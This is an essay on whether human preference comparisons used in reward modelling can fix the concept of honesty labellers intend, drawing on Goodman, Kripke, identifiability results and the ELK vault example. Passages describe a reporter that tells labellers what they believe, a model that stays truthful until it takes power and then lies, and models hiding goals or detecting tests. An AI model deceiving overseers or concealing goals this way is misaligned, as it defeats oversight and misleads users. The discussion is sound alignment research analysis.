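# Whether labelled comparisons can determine the value concept their labellers intend

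## What it would mean for comparisons to determine a concept

Developers often use comparisons to teach AI systems what people value. They show a person two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and ask which is better. Then they train the system to produce more of what people choose. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making chatbots more helpful, honest and harmless. The labels are finite, but the words behind them ("helpful", "honest", "harmless") should also cover cases that nobody has labelled. Whether the labels can determine what those words cover is partly a question of statistics and partly an old question in the philosophy of language, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

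### From pairs to scores

A labelled comparison is a record of which of two options a labeller judged better. The labeller is usually a person but can be a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual format, in which each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The record normally omits the labeller's reasons. The book warns against treating such records as ground truth. People judge under instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry, and they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

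From these records developers fit a reward model, a trained function r that gives each option a score, so that preferred options score higher. The usual bridge between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −1 gives 27%. Training reverses this calculation by adjusting the scores until the labels people gave are as probable as possible. If 73 labels out of 100 favour A, the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), which is very nearly 1.

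*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula and says they often fail in practice. They are that preferences are transitive, that a single score accounts for them, that only the difference between scores matters, and that each comparison is independent of the others and of who labelled it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, and no three scores can reproduce those choices. Two labellers who always disagree about a pair produce a fitted difference of zero, as do two who toss a coin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the formula as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

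Because the fit depends only on differences between scores, scores of 103 and 102 would have fitted as well as 3 and 2. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged. The paper combines several reward models, and the median of their scores means nothing if each model has its own constant. It therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This lets the scores be combined, but it is a convention that the labels don't support over any other.

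A comparison can show that one answer is more honest than another without showing that either is honest, since both may be lies. Comparisons could therefore directly determine only the comparative concept "more honest than". To get to "honest", someone has to add a cut-off, for instance by labelling single answers as factual or not. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this kind of data leaves no constant undetermined.

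### A list and a condition

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) defines the extension of a general term as the class of all things of which the term is true. The extension of "square number" is the class of numbers 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The extension of a comparative is a class of ordered pairs. For example, the extension of "more honest than" contains every pair of answers whose first member is more honest than its second.

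The intension of a concept is the condition that settles, for any possible case, whether the concept applies. For "square number" the condition is being some whole number multiplied by itself. The extension is the things that meet the condition. Bealer, in *Intensional entities*, traces this distinction back through the Port-Royal logicians of the seventeenth century, for whom the idea of a triangle included three lines, three angles and the equality of those angles to two right angles. On the standard view that Bealer reports, intension determines extension, since once the condition is given, the facts settle which things meet it. Extension does not determine intension, because different conditions can pick out the same things.

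Concepts are not extensional, because two different concepts can apply to the same things, whereas two sets with the same members are the same set. A list of honest answers, however long, does not determine whether the next answer is honest. The same sentence, "the bridge is safe", is honest from an engineer who has inspected the bridge and found it sound, but a lie from one who has seen the crack. Whether it is honest depends on a condition, roughly that speakers say what they believe.

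For other value concepts, nobody can state the condition as neatly, and whether a new case qualifies depends on something more like the concept's purpose, such as our reason for calling things helpful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes applying "helpful" as a small computation in which we estimate the goals of the person who needs help and then judge whether the action served them. The paper classes helpfulness and honesty as thick concepts, meaning that they both describe and evaluate. A preference, by contrast, is thin. Mathematically it is "just some ordering of two options", which may reflect a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgment.

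One could let the list of comparisons itself stand for what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a version of this in which the list compares entire histories of the universe. They object that it would take up enormous space and give "little to no action guidance in novel choice situations". A reward model avoids this objection because it is a compact function that also scores new options. But those new scores come from the function, and the list alone doesn't determine which of the functions that fit it to use.

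### Three gaps between the labels and the concept

The intended concept is the one the labellers mean to apply. A rival concept agrees with every label given but differs from the intended concept somewhere the labels don't cover.

Concepts that fit the same labels can still differ, most obviously on the actual cases that nobody labelled. This gap is already large in toy problems. If an answer is described by four yes-or-no features, such as whether it is accurate, polite, brief and sourced, there are sixteen kinds of answer, or outcomes. They can be ranked strictly from best to worst in 16! ways, which is 20,922,789,888,000. Suppose ten error-free comparisons form a chain, in which the first outcome beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on until the tenth beats the eleventh. If preferences are transitive, these ten labels settle all 55 pairs among the eleven outcomes.

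Five outcomes remain. The twelfth can go into any of 12 places in the existing order (at the top, at the bottom or in between), the thirteenth into any of 13, and so on up to 16 for the last. The number of complete rankings that still fit every label is therefore

12 × 13 × 14 × 15 × 16 = 16!/11! = 524,160.

The chain is a favourable arrangement. Eight comparisons that pair off the sixteen outcomes leave 81,729,648,000 possible rankings. For any pair, one of the two replies leaves at least half of the remaining candidates, so no plan can guarantee a full ranking of sixteen outcomes in fewer than 45 comparisons. Real answers have more than four features, so they have even more possible rankings. This does not make learning hopeless, because the count includes every conceivable ranking and a learner need not consider them all. But something other than the labels has to rule out many of the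 rankings.

Even if the labellers labelled every case that will ever arise, they would leave out cases that are possible but never occur. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. A learner could see every animal that ever lived, correctly sorted, and be unable to tell which term the sorting was for. A creature with a heart and no kidneys would settle the question, but there aren't any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on properties notes that being spherical and weighing two kilos could, by accident, apply to exactly the same things. The same could happen with values. If every honest answer in history had been short and every dishonest one long, "honest" and "short" would share an extension.

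Merely possible cases matter in machine learning because training can make them actual. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that training a language model against its scores then shifts the distribution of the answers that the reward model has to judge. Training tends to push the language model towards whatever scores well, including answers that nobody would otherwise have written. Two concepts that agree on every existing answer can differ on these new ones, just as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" would differ on a creature with a heart and no kidneys.

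Finally, two concepts can agree in every possible case and still be different. Every triangular figure is necessarily trilateral, and vice versa, but "triangular" is about angles and "trilateral" is about sides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on properties gives the example of Sam, who believes that he has drawn a triangle but does not believe that he has drawn a closed three-sided shape. Philosophers call such distinctions hyperintensional and disagree about what explains them. Some deny that triangularity and trilaterality are two properties. Others hold that there is one property but two concepts of it, so the difference is in how Sam thinks about the figure, not in the figure itself.

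No label can help decide between "triangular" and "trilateral", because a label records a verdict on a case and the two concepts give the same verdict on every case. Choosing the wrong one does little harm, since a system that applied "trilateral" without error would return every verdict the labellers wanted from "triangular". "Trilateral" is not a rival under the definition above.

The gap does affect some marginal cases. A system that counts sides and one that counts angles will probably make mistakes on different blurry drawings. Labellers, too, react to changes in wording that don't change the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) cites a well-known framing effect in which people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when told of a 40% chance of success than when told of a 60% chance of failure. So two answers with necessarily equivalent content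 can get different labels. Still, most of the dispute about comparisons concerns unlabelled or merely possible cases, where the rival concepts do apply to different things.

### An honest answer, or one that the labeller believes

A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. One part predicts what the camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be confident of the right answer. The original uses plain questions and answers, but in a version with comparisons, a labeller would watch the video, read two answers and mark the more honest one.

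In an easy case, a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, and the labeller prefers the answer "It is gone" to "It is still there". That label fits the concept *honest answer*, but it fits *answer the labeller believes* equally well, because the labeller saw the theft. In a harder case, the thief leaves a fake so good that no viewer could notice the swap, although the predicting part of the system has detected it. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, answers that the diamond is gone. A reporter that reports the labeller's belief, which they call the human simulator, answers that it is still there. If the labellers made no mistakes on the easy cases, the two reporters give the same answers on the whole training set.

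Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a software version of the example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A system learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the system might learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, which differ when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

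Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing asked about, and honest if it gives the value the answerer thinks most probable, so an honest system can be wrong. In the vault example, the system has the facts right, so its honest answer is also truthful. The only contrast that matters there is between that answer and what the labeller believes.

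These two concepts differ in intension, since anyone can describe a case where only one applies. They also differ in extension if a labeller is ever fooled, which is plausible. A few more labels would not distinguish them, because the labels come from the person whose beliefs are in question.

### What "determine" can mean

"Determine" has at least three meanings here, so if one person says that comparisons determine the concept of honesty and another denies it, both may be right.

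One question is what makes it true that the labellers mean honesty rather than "whatever I believe". An observer who knew everything about the labellers' behaviour would still face this question. The labels might be part of the answer, or the answer might lie instead in the instructions the labellers read, their intentions, or how other people use the word "honest".

The statistician's question is whether a learner could work out from the labels which concept the labellers intend. Philosophers say that a hypothesis is underdetermined when the evidence fits other hypotheses too. Statisticians have a more precise notion, identifiability. A function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, rather than only narrow the options to a set of functions that contains it. The free constant in the Bradley–Terry formula is a harmless failure of identifiability, since no number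 of further comparisons would reveal whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. The vault case may be a failure of the same kind with much worse consequences.

An engineer may set aside meaning and evidence and ask a causal question: does training on these labels produce a system that acts on the concept? Friedl and colleagues define one way this can go wrong, goal misgeneralisation. An agent performs optimally on the training objective in all the training conditions. In new conditions it remains capable but pursues a different goal, and does very badly on the original objective.

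What labellers mean, what their labels determine and what training produces can all differ in practice. Labellers can mean honesty even if their labels don't distinguish it from another concept. Training can settle on something other than honesty even if the labels contain enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to identify it. Training can also arrive at honesty when the labels fit both concepts. Christiano and colleagues think it "not obvious" which of the two reporters would emerge from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. If the bias happens to favour honesty, the engineer gets the intended result, but nobody could know this in advance from the labelled cases, because the good and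 bad outcomes look the same on them.

People who have worked on the question give roughly six answers. Sceptics hold that no finite set of examples is enough, because invented concepts such as Nelson Goodman's "grue" and Saul Kripke's "quus" fit every example so far but differ from the ordinary concepts on new cases. Others grant that examples can teach a good deal, but hold that comparisons reveal only part of what people value because they also depend on the labeller's choices and beliefs. Learning theorists can reply that comparisons suffice if the learner may consider only a limited set of candidates. Others hope that the learner already has the concept. If a system has picked up something close to honesty from human language, the labels would only need to single it out. Some want to rely less on examples and have developers state the concept in words and explain the reasons for it. And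 some would leave the concept open, so that the system keeps several candidates and asks people about the cases where those candidates differ.

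## The view that no finite set of examples is enough

The most sceptical answer starts from the fact that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, illustrate this with the series 2, 4, 8. One natural continuation is 16, because each number doubles the one before. If the rule is to add 2 and 4 alternately, the next number is 10. A cubic formula can also give 2, 4, 8 and then 7004.

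Such formulas are easy to make. The expression n² − n + 2 gives 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2 and 3. Adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) doesn't change those values for any number c, because the added part is zero at all three points. The fourth term is then 14 + 6c, so c = 1/3 gives 16, c = −2/3 gives 10 and c = 1165 gives 7004. For any fourth number, some value of c produces it, and a longer series needs one more bracket for each extra term.

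The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke showed how hard it is to say why 16 would be a sensible continuation and 7004 a silly one.

### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman supposes that every emerald examined before some time t is green, so people expect the rest to be green too. He then defines a new word, "grue". A thing examined before t is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Every emerald in the sample is therefore both green and grue, and fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after t will be blue rather than green.

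An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue. Chow points out in *Goodman's original definition of grue* that the definition depends on when people examine a thing. In a world where all emeralds are grue, people happen to examine the green ones first.

Goodman argues that we cannot dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He introduces a partner word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so their definition of "green" would mention a time too.

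Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have a long record of making predictions with "green" but not with "grue", and on this view that record entitles us to project only the first word. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this solution has had surprisingly little attention. Entrenchment bases the difference between the words on the history of our language, not on the emeralds. That is awkward for a learner without that history, though a system trained on human text may have absorbed enough of it.

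Honesty can get the same treatment. Let t be the moment when labelling stops. For prompts that labellers saw before t, one answer is "more gronest" than another if it is more honest, and for all other prompts if it is less honest. Suppose that a reward model r scores answers for honesty. A second reward model, r*, can score them for gronesty:

r*(x, A) = r(x, A) if labellers saw prompt x before t, and −r(x, A) otherwise.

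Suppose two scoring functions, r and r*, give the same scores on prompts written before time t, which include all the labelled ones. On later prompts, r* reverses the difference in score that r gives any two answers. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so every labelled pair has the same difference in score under both functions, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives every label the same probability under both. If r scores two answers to a later prompt 3 and 2, it predicts that a labeller will pick the first 73% of the time, while r* predicts 27%. Collecting more labels after t rules out this r*, but not another with a later t.

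### Quus

Goodman assumes that we know what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks which generalisation the evidence supports. Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) attacks this assumption by developing an argument Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the argument in detail. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic agrees that the sum of the two numbers is 125, but says that you have never used "+" for addition. You used it for another function, quaddition, or "quus":

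x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit quus, so the sceptic suggests that you meant quus by "+" and should answer 5 if you want to go on using it as you always meant it. The sceptic admits that this is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. You may cite anything about your past behaviour or your mind, and the sceptic grants you a perfect memory. The fact must make it true that you meant plus rather than quus, and it must show why 125 is the answer you *ought* to give, not merely the one you will give.

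A labeller could face the same sceptic. Suppose she has never compared answers longer than 2,000 words. If two answers are both within that length, the "more quonest" one is the more honest one. If either is longer, the "more quonest" one is the shorter one. She now marks an honest answer of 3,000 words as better than a dishonest one of 2,500. The sceptic tells her that by "more honest" she has always meant "more quonest", so she has just made a mistake by her own standard. None of her earlier labels contradicts this claim.

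Kripke noticed that "grue" could be used to pose either Goodman's puzzle or Wittgenstein's. In the passage that *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) quotes, Goodman's question is why we don't predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. Wittgenstein's question is who is to say that I didn't mean grue by "green" in the past, so that I should now call the sky green and not the grass.

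The difference matters to anyone training a model on comparisons. A developer who worries about gronesty lacks evidence about what the labellers mean, and an all-knowing adviser could in principle tell them. Kripke's sceptic says that even this adviser could not answer, because there is no fact about what the labellers mean.

### The facts that Kripke considers

The sceptic works through about ten kinds of fact, including instructions, which developers usually give labellers. Perhaps the labeller means honesty because her guidelines tell her to prefer the answer with fewer false statements. In Kripke's version, someone adds by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that perhaps by "count" this person always meant "quount", which gives a deviant result for large heaps. The word "false" in the guidelines also has only a finite history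 of use, so the rule containing it needs another rule to interpret it, and that rule needs another, with no obvious end.

Kripke gives the most attention to dispositions. On this view, I mean plus because I am disposed to answer any addition problem with the sum. But my dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for me to take in before I die, so my dispositions also fit a function that matches addition for the numbers I can take in and gives 5 for the rest. A defender can say that with a bigger brain and a longer life I would still give the sum. Kripke answers that nobody knows what such a creature would do (it might go mad), and that if we stipulate that it carries out my intentions, we assume what we were trying to explain. His point about the bigger brain seems to me the weakest part of the case, since physicists say useful things about frictionless surfaces, which don't exist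 either.

Mistakes are a more serious problem. Someone may be disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6. If their dispositions determine what they mean, we cannot say, as we would like to, that they mean addition and get it wrong. Similarly, if labellers reliably prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, a strict dispositionalist would have to conclude that by "more honest" they mean something like "more convincing". In the vault example, the reporter that gives the answer the labeller believes would then be applying the intended concept, and the direct translator would be in error. Kripke's most general objection is that a meaning determines what people should do, while dispositions only describe what they will do.

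Simplicity is a more familiar reply, because scientists use it to choose between theories. On this reply, plus is a simpler hypothesis than quus about what I meant. Kripke responds that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is some fact for them to be about. Simplicity may well be a good answer to Goodman, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that there is such a fact.

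The remaining proposals locate meaning in the mind. One is that meaning plus is an experience with a distinctive feel, which I recognise by introspection. But even if I got a special kind of headache whenever I saw a plus sign, I could not work out from it whether to answer 125 or 5. The other proposal is that meaning plus is a basic state that consists in nothing else. Kripke concedes that this "may in a sense be irrefutable" but calls it desperate, because it doesn't explain how a state in a finite mind could settle infinitely many cases in advance.

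Many philosophers are unconvinced, and some still defend versions of the dispositional view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Baker and Hacker regard the whole argument as absurd, because if no word means anything, neither do the sceptic's words. Kripke also finds that conclusion intolerable, and he then tries to avoid it.

### What a community adds

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker constitutes meaning plus. He proposes that we ask when people are entitled to say "Jones means plus" and how saying it is useful to them, rather than what would make it true. They are entitled to say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough. For example, a customer hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", the grocer counts out five, and both are satisfied. If either started giving bizarre answers, the other would stop attributing the ordinary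 meanings to him.

Correction is central to this account. For someone who has lived alone since birth, whatever seems right is right, so he cannot make a mistake. In a community, other people can tell him that the thing he calls green is blue.

This account suits labelling fairly well, since developers can compare one labeller's verdicts with another's. Under it, we could credit a reward model with the concept of honesty when its scores agree with ours in enough cases, but we would withdraw that credit as soon as its scores diverged from ours. Because the credit is based only on agreement so far, it gives a developer no assurance about how the model will score a theft that nobody has yet imagined.

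Several philosophers doubt that appealing to a community, rather than one speaker, helps. Simon Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, so everyone together could be following the deviant rule, and that on the community view whatever seems right to the community is right. Wright (1984) likewise holds that a community can support only a "thinner" notion of correctness, and that it can't secure objective meaning any better than a lone speaker can. This is a serious problem for a value word, because if every labeller believed that the diamond was still in the vault, their agreement would make "It is still there" the correct answer even if the diamond were gone.

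I think the communal view can be defended against this if we count more than verdicts as part of the practice. People who care about honesty also open the vault, question the witness and take back things they said earlier, which allows a community to discover its own mistakes. But a comparison records the labeller's verdict and usually not what would make them retract it.

### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

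Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, extends the scepticism from comparisons to every way of training or inspecting a language model. The essay, written for Scientific American, restates what Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, describes as a proof. The proof draws on both Goodman and Kripke and appeared at length in the journal *AI & Society*.

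1. A language model could learn any of a practically infinite number of functions, because people can give it endlessly many prompts and put it in endlessly many situations.
2. To align a model reliably, researchers must know how it will behave across all those situations.
3. They can learn this only from evidence, either by watching what the model does or by studying its internal workings, and the evidence always comes from a tiny part of the range.
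4. For every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned functions fit it equally well.
5. So no evidence can show that a model has learned an aligned function.

Arvan's example for the fourth step compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule on which the model is truthful only until it takes power over humanity at the start of 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. That date has passed without a takeover, so this rule can no longer produce a lie, but the same argument works with a future date. Arvan argues that giving the model a goal in words, such as doing what people prefer, would not help either, because it might have learned a misaligned interpretation of the words. The regress of rules that arises for the labeller therefore arises for the model too.

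The journal version adds that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence comes in. It concludes that we can only handle AI as we handle people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

Some of the quantities that the argument treats as infinite are very large but finite. If a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible prompts exactly 1,000 units long. Arvan puts ChatGPT at around 1.75 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each can take at most 2 to the power of 28 trillion combinations of values. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of either, so the third step of the argument still holds. But a model with fixed parameters also has no internal clock. To change its behaviour at midnight, it would have to detect the date, or its new power, from something in its input.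 Testers can fake a date fairly easily, but faking control over humanity is harder, and Arvan adds that models can often detect when people are testing them.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Children also learn "honest" from a limited number of examples and corrections. Infinitely many other concepts fit everything they have heard, yet people mostly agree on how the word applies to new cases. If the mere existence of those other concepts made it impossible to know what a language model had learned, it would be equally impossible to know what a child had learned, or what a colleague will mean by "honest" tomorrow.

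Arvan accepts part of the comparison, since the proposed remedy is to treat AI systems as we treat each other. But the remedy relies on the kind of inference that the argument rules out. Police deter theft only if people who have responded to the threat of arrest so far will keep responding to it. People's past behaviour fits both "responds to deterrence" and "responds to deterrence until next January". If we may trust the first description of people, we need a reason why we may never trust a similar description of a model.

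People may extend words in the same way because they share a biology and a kind of upbringing. *Concept Alignment* (2024), which draws on Quine's view that evidence leaves meaning and reference indeterminate, asks whether we can assume that an AI system's English words mean what a friend's would. The forum post *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* makes a similar point about physics, where infinitely many theories predict that gravity will fail in some future year. The post accepts that we can safely prefer the simplest theory in physics, but not for language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended effects. That seems to me the best defence available, but it is a claim about what training does to neural networks, so it needs experimental support and can't be proved just by counting functions.

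One reply to the forum post takes its counterexample from engineering. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million on a recall because its Pentium processor made errors in division. Testing a divider on all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit numbers would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests a second, so Intel turned to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. A finite amount of work can therefore establish how a device will behave on cases that nobody has tried. But engineers can prove that a circuit divides correctly because mathematicians have already defined division exactly, and honesty has no such definition.

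### Rivals that fit and rivals that are likely

The fourth step of the argument is that many misaligned functions fit the evidence, but it doesn't follow that they are probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it was beforehand) multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If two hypotheses both predicted the evidence perfectly, the evidence doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

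Infinitely many rival hypotheses can share a very small probability. Suppose we give 99% to "the model tells the truth" and divide the last 1% among infinitely many rivals, on which the model starts lying on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on, with each getting half as much as the one before. Ten days without a lie rule out the first ten rivals and leave the rest with a combined probability of about one in 100,000. We can't work out the probabilities from the number of hypotheses alone, and we can't give infinitely many hypotheses equal shares, because the shares would not add up to one.

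A sceptic has two decent answers. One is Goodman's symmetry, which is that what seems simple depends on the concepts we start with. We gave the truthful rule 99% because it seemed simple to us, but a neural network may not start with our concepts. We would then need to find out what training favours, and those who think that learners already have suitable concepts hope it favours the truthful rule.

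The other answer relies on a motive instead of dates. Arvan argues that a model with misaligned goals would often do best by hiding them until it had power. If the whole 1% is assigned to a single rival of that kind, ten days of honest answers no longer reduce it, and neither would a thousand, because a model waiting for power would also have answered honestly. This worry is much stronger than the one about infinity, and it needs only one rival. It shows that ordinary testing may be unable to lower the probability of a concealed goal, though not that the probability was high to begin with.

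The same is true of more ordinary rivals, such as "the answer the labeller believes". This concept is no stranger than "the honest answer", and a learner might reach it without any condition about dates or power. A few plausible rivals like this matter more to someone collecting comparisons than infinitely many grue-like ones.

The acceptable probability also depends on what "reliably" means. In an answer to the forum post, Seth Herd grants that permanent alignment is impossible in the limit, as anything permanent probably is, but thinks failure could take far longer than the universe will last. If reliable alignment means certainty about every future situation, Arvan is right that we can't have it, though we don't have that certainty about bridges either.

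### Meaning and behaviour

Even if Kripke's argument succeeds, it implies nothing about what people will do. The sceptic expects them to keep answering 125 to 68 + 57, not to start answering 5, and Kripke's Wittgenstein treats their agreement as a brute fact. Similarly, a trained network's parameters and input fix the scores it computes, whether or not there is any fact about what it "means" by honesty. Predicting how it will score new answers is a hard problem for a developer, but that problem is closer to Goodman's puzzle than to Kripke's.

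Kripke's puzzle matters for alignment because a system can be aligned with what labellers mean by "honest" only if they mean something by it. If their meaning extends no further than their agreement, there may be no right or wrong answer for the system to give in cases they have not yet agreed on. A developer can still do as grocers and customers do, relying on shared practice and asking people when a new kind of case comes up. This works well enough for answers people can check, but it helps much less with the swapped diamond, where the labellers would all agree and all be wrong.

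## The view that comparisons reveal only part of what is valued

The swapped diamond would trouble even a developer who had an answer to Kripke's sceptic. Suppose labellers mean something definite by "honest", and the developer can collect as many comparisons as she likes. People who hold the view in this section expect her to learn a great deal from the comparisons, but they also expect something about the labellers' values to remain undetermined. This is because a label depends on how the labeller chooses and what they believe as well as on what they value, and it doesn't record the three separately. Much of their work is proving exactly what remains undetermined.

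### Ambiguities that matter and ambiguities that don't

Most of the proofs concern tasks with several steps, such as steering a robot through a building. A reward function scores each step. A trajectory is a record of the steps taken, and its return is the sum of their scores. Later steps usually count for less, because the sum multiplies the second score by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on.

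*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) groups together reward functions that would generate exactly the same data, so that no amount of that data could separate them. The paper then sorts the functions again by what the developer wants to compute from them, such as the best way for the robot to behave. If all the functions in each data group lead to the same best behaviour, it doesn't matter which of them the learner ends up with. In symbols, the data are good enough if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), where f(R) is the data that reward function R generates and g(R) is what the developer wants to compute from R.

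In one harmless case, a robot walks from a hall through a corridor to a kitchen, where its task ends. The first reward function gives 10 points for entering the kitchen and nothing for any other step, and γ is ½. The direct route has a return of 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. A second reward function gives 2 points for entering the corridor and 6 for going on to the kitchen, but takes away 4 for turning back to the hall and 2 for standing still in the corridor. The direct route again has a return of 2 + ½ × 6 = 5. If the robot reaches the corridor, turns back to the hall and then takes the direct route, its return is 10/8 = 1.25 under the first function and 2 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 under the second.

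This is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ to each place (here 4 to the corridor and 0 to the others) and adds γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place) to the score of every step. The robot gets a bonus for entering the corridor and loses it when it leaves. Comparisons between whole trajectories from the hall can't distinguish the two functions, and the developer doesn't need to distinguish them, since the same behaviour scores best under both.

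*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the missing information can lead to the wrong choice. A safe action scores 0. A risky action is equally likely to produce a loss, which scores −10, or a win. If a win scores 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if a win scores 9, it averages −0.5 and is the worse one. A labeller who compares the outcomes without error will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so no number of these labels would reveal whether to take the risk. An assistant faces this kind of choice when it must either give a confident answer or admit that it doesn't know.

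A labeller's mistakes can reveal how strongly she prefers one result to another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she would wrongly prefer the safe result to the win about 17 times in a million if the win is worth 11, and about 123 times in a million if it is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if labellers compare every possible pair of trajectory fragments infinitely many times, and their mistakes follow the formula exactly, the comparisons determine the scores of all steps except impossible ones. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. In practice, it seems unlikely that anyone could learn how much a patient values recovery from the difference between 17 and 123 mistakes in a million.

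The same ambiguity can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that the free constant for each prompt is harmless for chatbots. But suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the score of every step makes it gain 1 point per step instead, yet comparisons between fragments of equal length come out the same, because both totals rise by the same amount. Originally, reaching the goal in three steps (−3) beat wandering for ten (−10). After the change, wandering scores 10 and reaching the goal scores only 3, so the best policy is to avoid the goal, as Knox and colleagues point out. Comparing fragments of different lengths would resolve the ambiguity, so what remains ambiguous depends on which pairs the labellers see.

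Whether this matters also depends on where the developer uses the result. The scores of impossible steps do no harm while those steps remain impossible. If the robot moves to a building where they can happen, only the learner's inductive bias constrains how it will value them, because the labels don't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about chatbots, where comparisons identify differences in reward only among the kinds of answer that people compared. "Gronest" relies on the same lack of constraint.

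### Judging the result or the decision

This report has so far assumed that the labeller chooses the trajectory with the higher return. Knox and colleagues doubt that people choose this way. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall and a crash is imminent when the clip ends. In the other, the car gets out of a dangerous position with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though it is the only one in which the car is damaged.

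A learner that assumes labellers compare returns would have to conclude that scraping a wall is better than driving towards one. Knox and colleagues propose that labellers compare regret instead, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best that the driver could have done. If nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (points scored during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the best total still achievable from a position. Suppose that a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5, and that the first car starts in safety but can no longer avoid the crash. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car could not have escaped without a scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The regret model predicts that people will almost always prefer the second clip. The usual model compares 0 with −5, and predicts that they will prefer it less than 1% of the time.

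The distinction also matters for honesty. Someone might say that a bridge is safe while believing that it isn't, and happen to be right. A labeller who judges the result will prefer this answer to an honest mistake, while one who judges the decision will prefer the honest mistake. The first labeller's comparisons train a model to be truthful, and the second's train it to be honest. If the developer mistakes one kind of label for the other, more labels will only make her more confident in the wrong account of what the labellers value.

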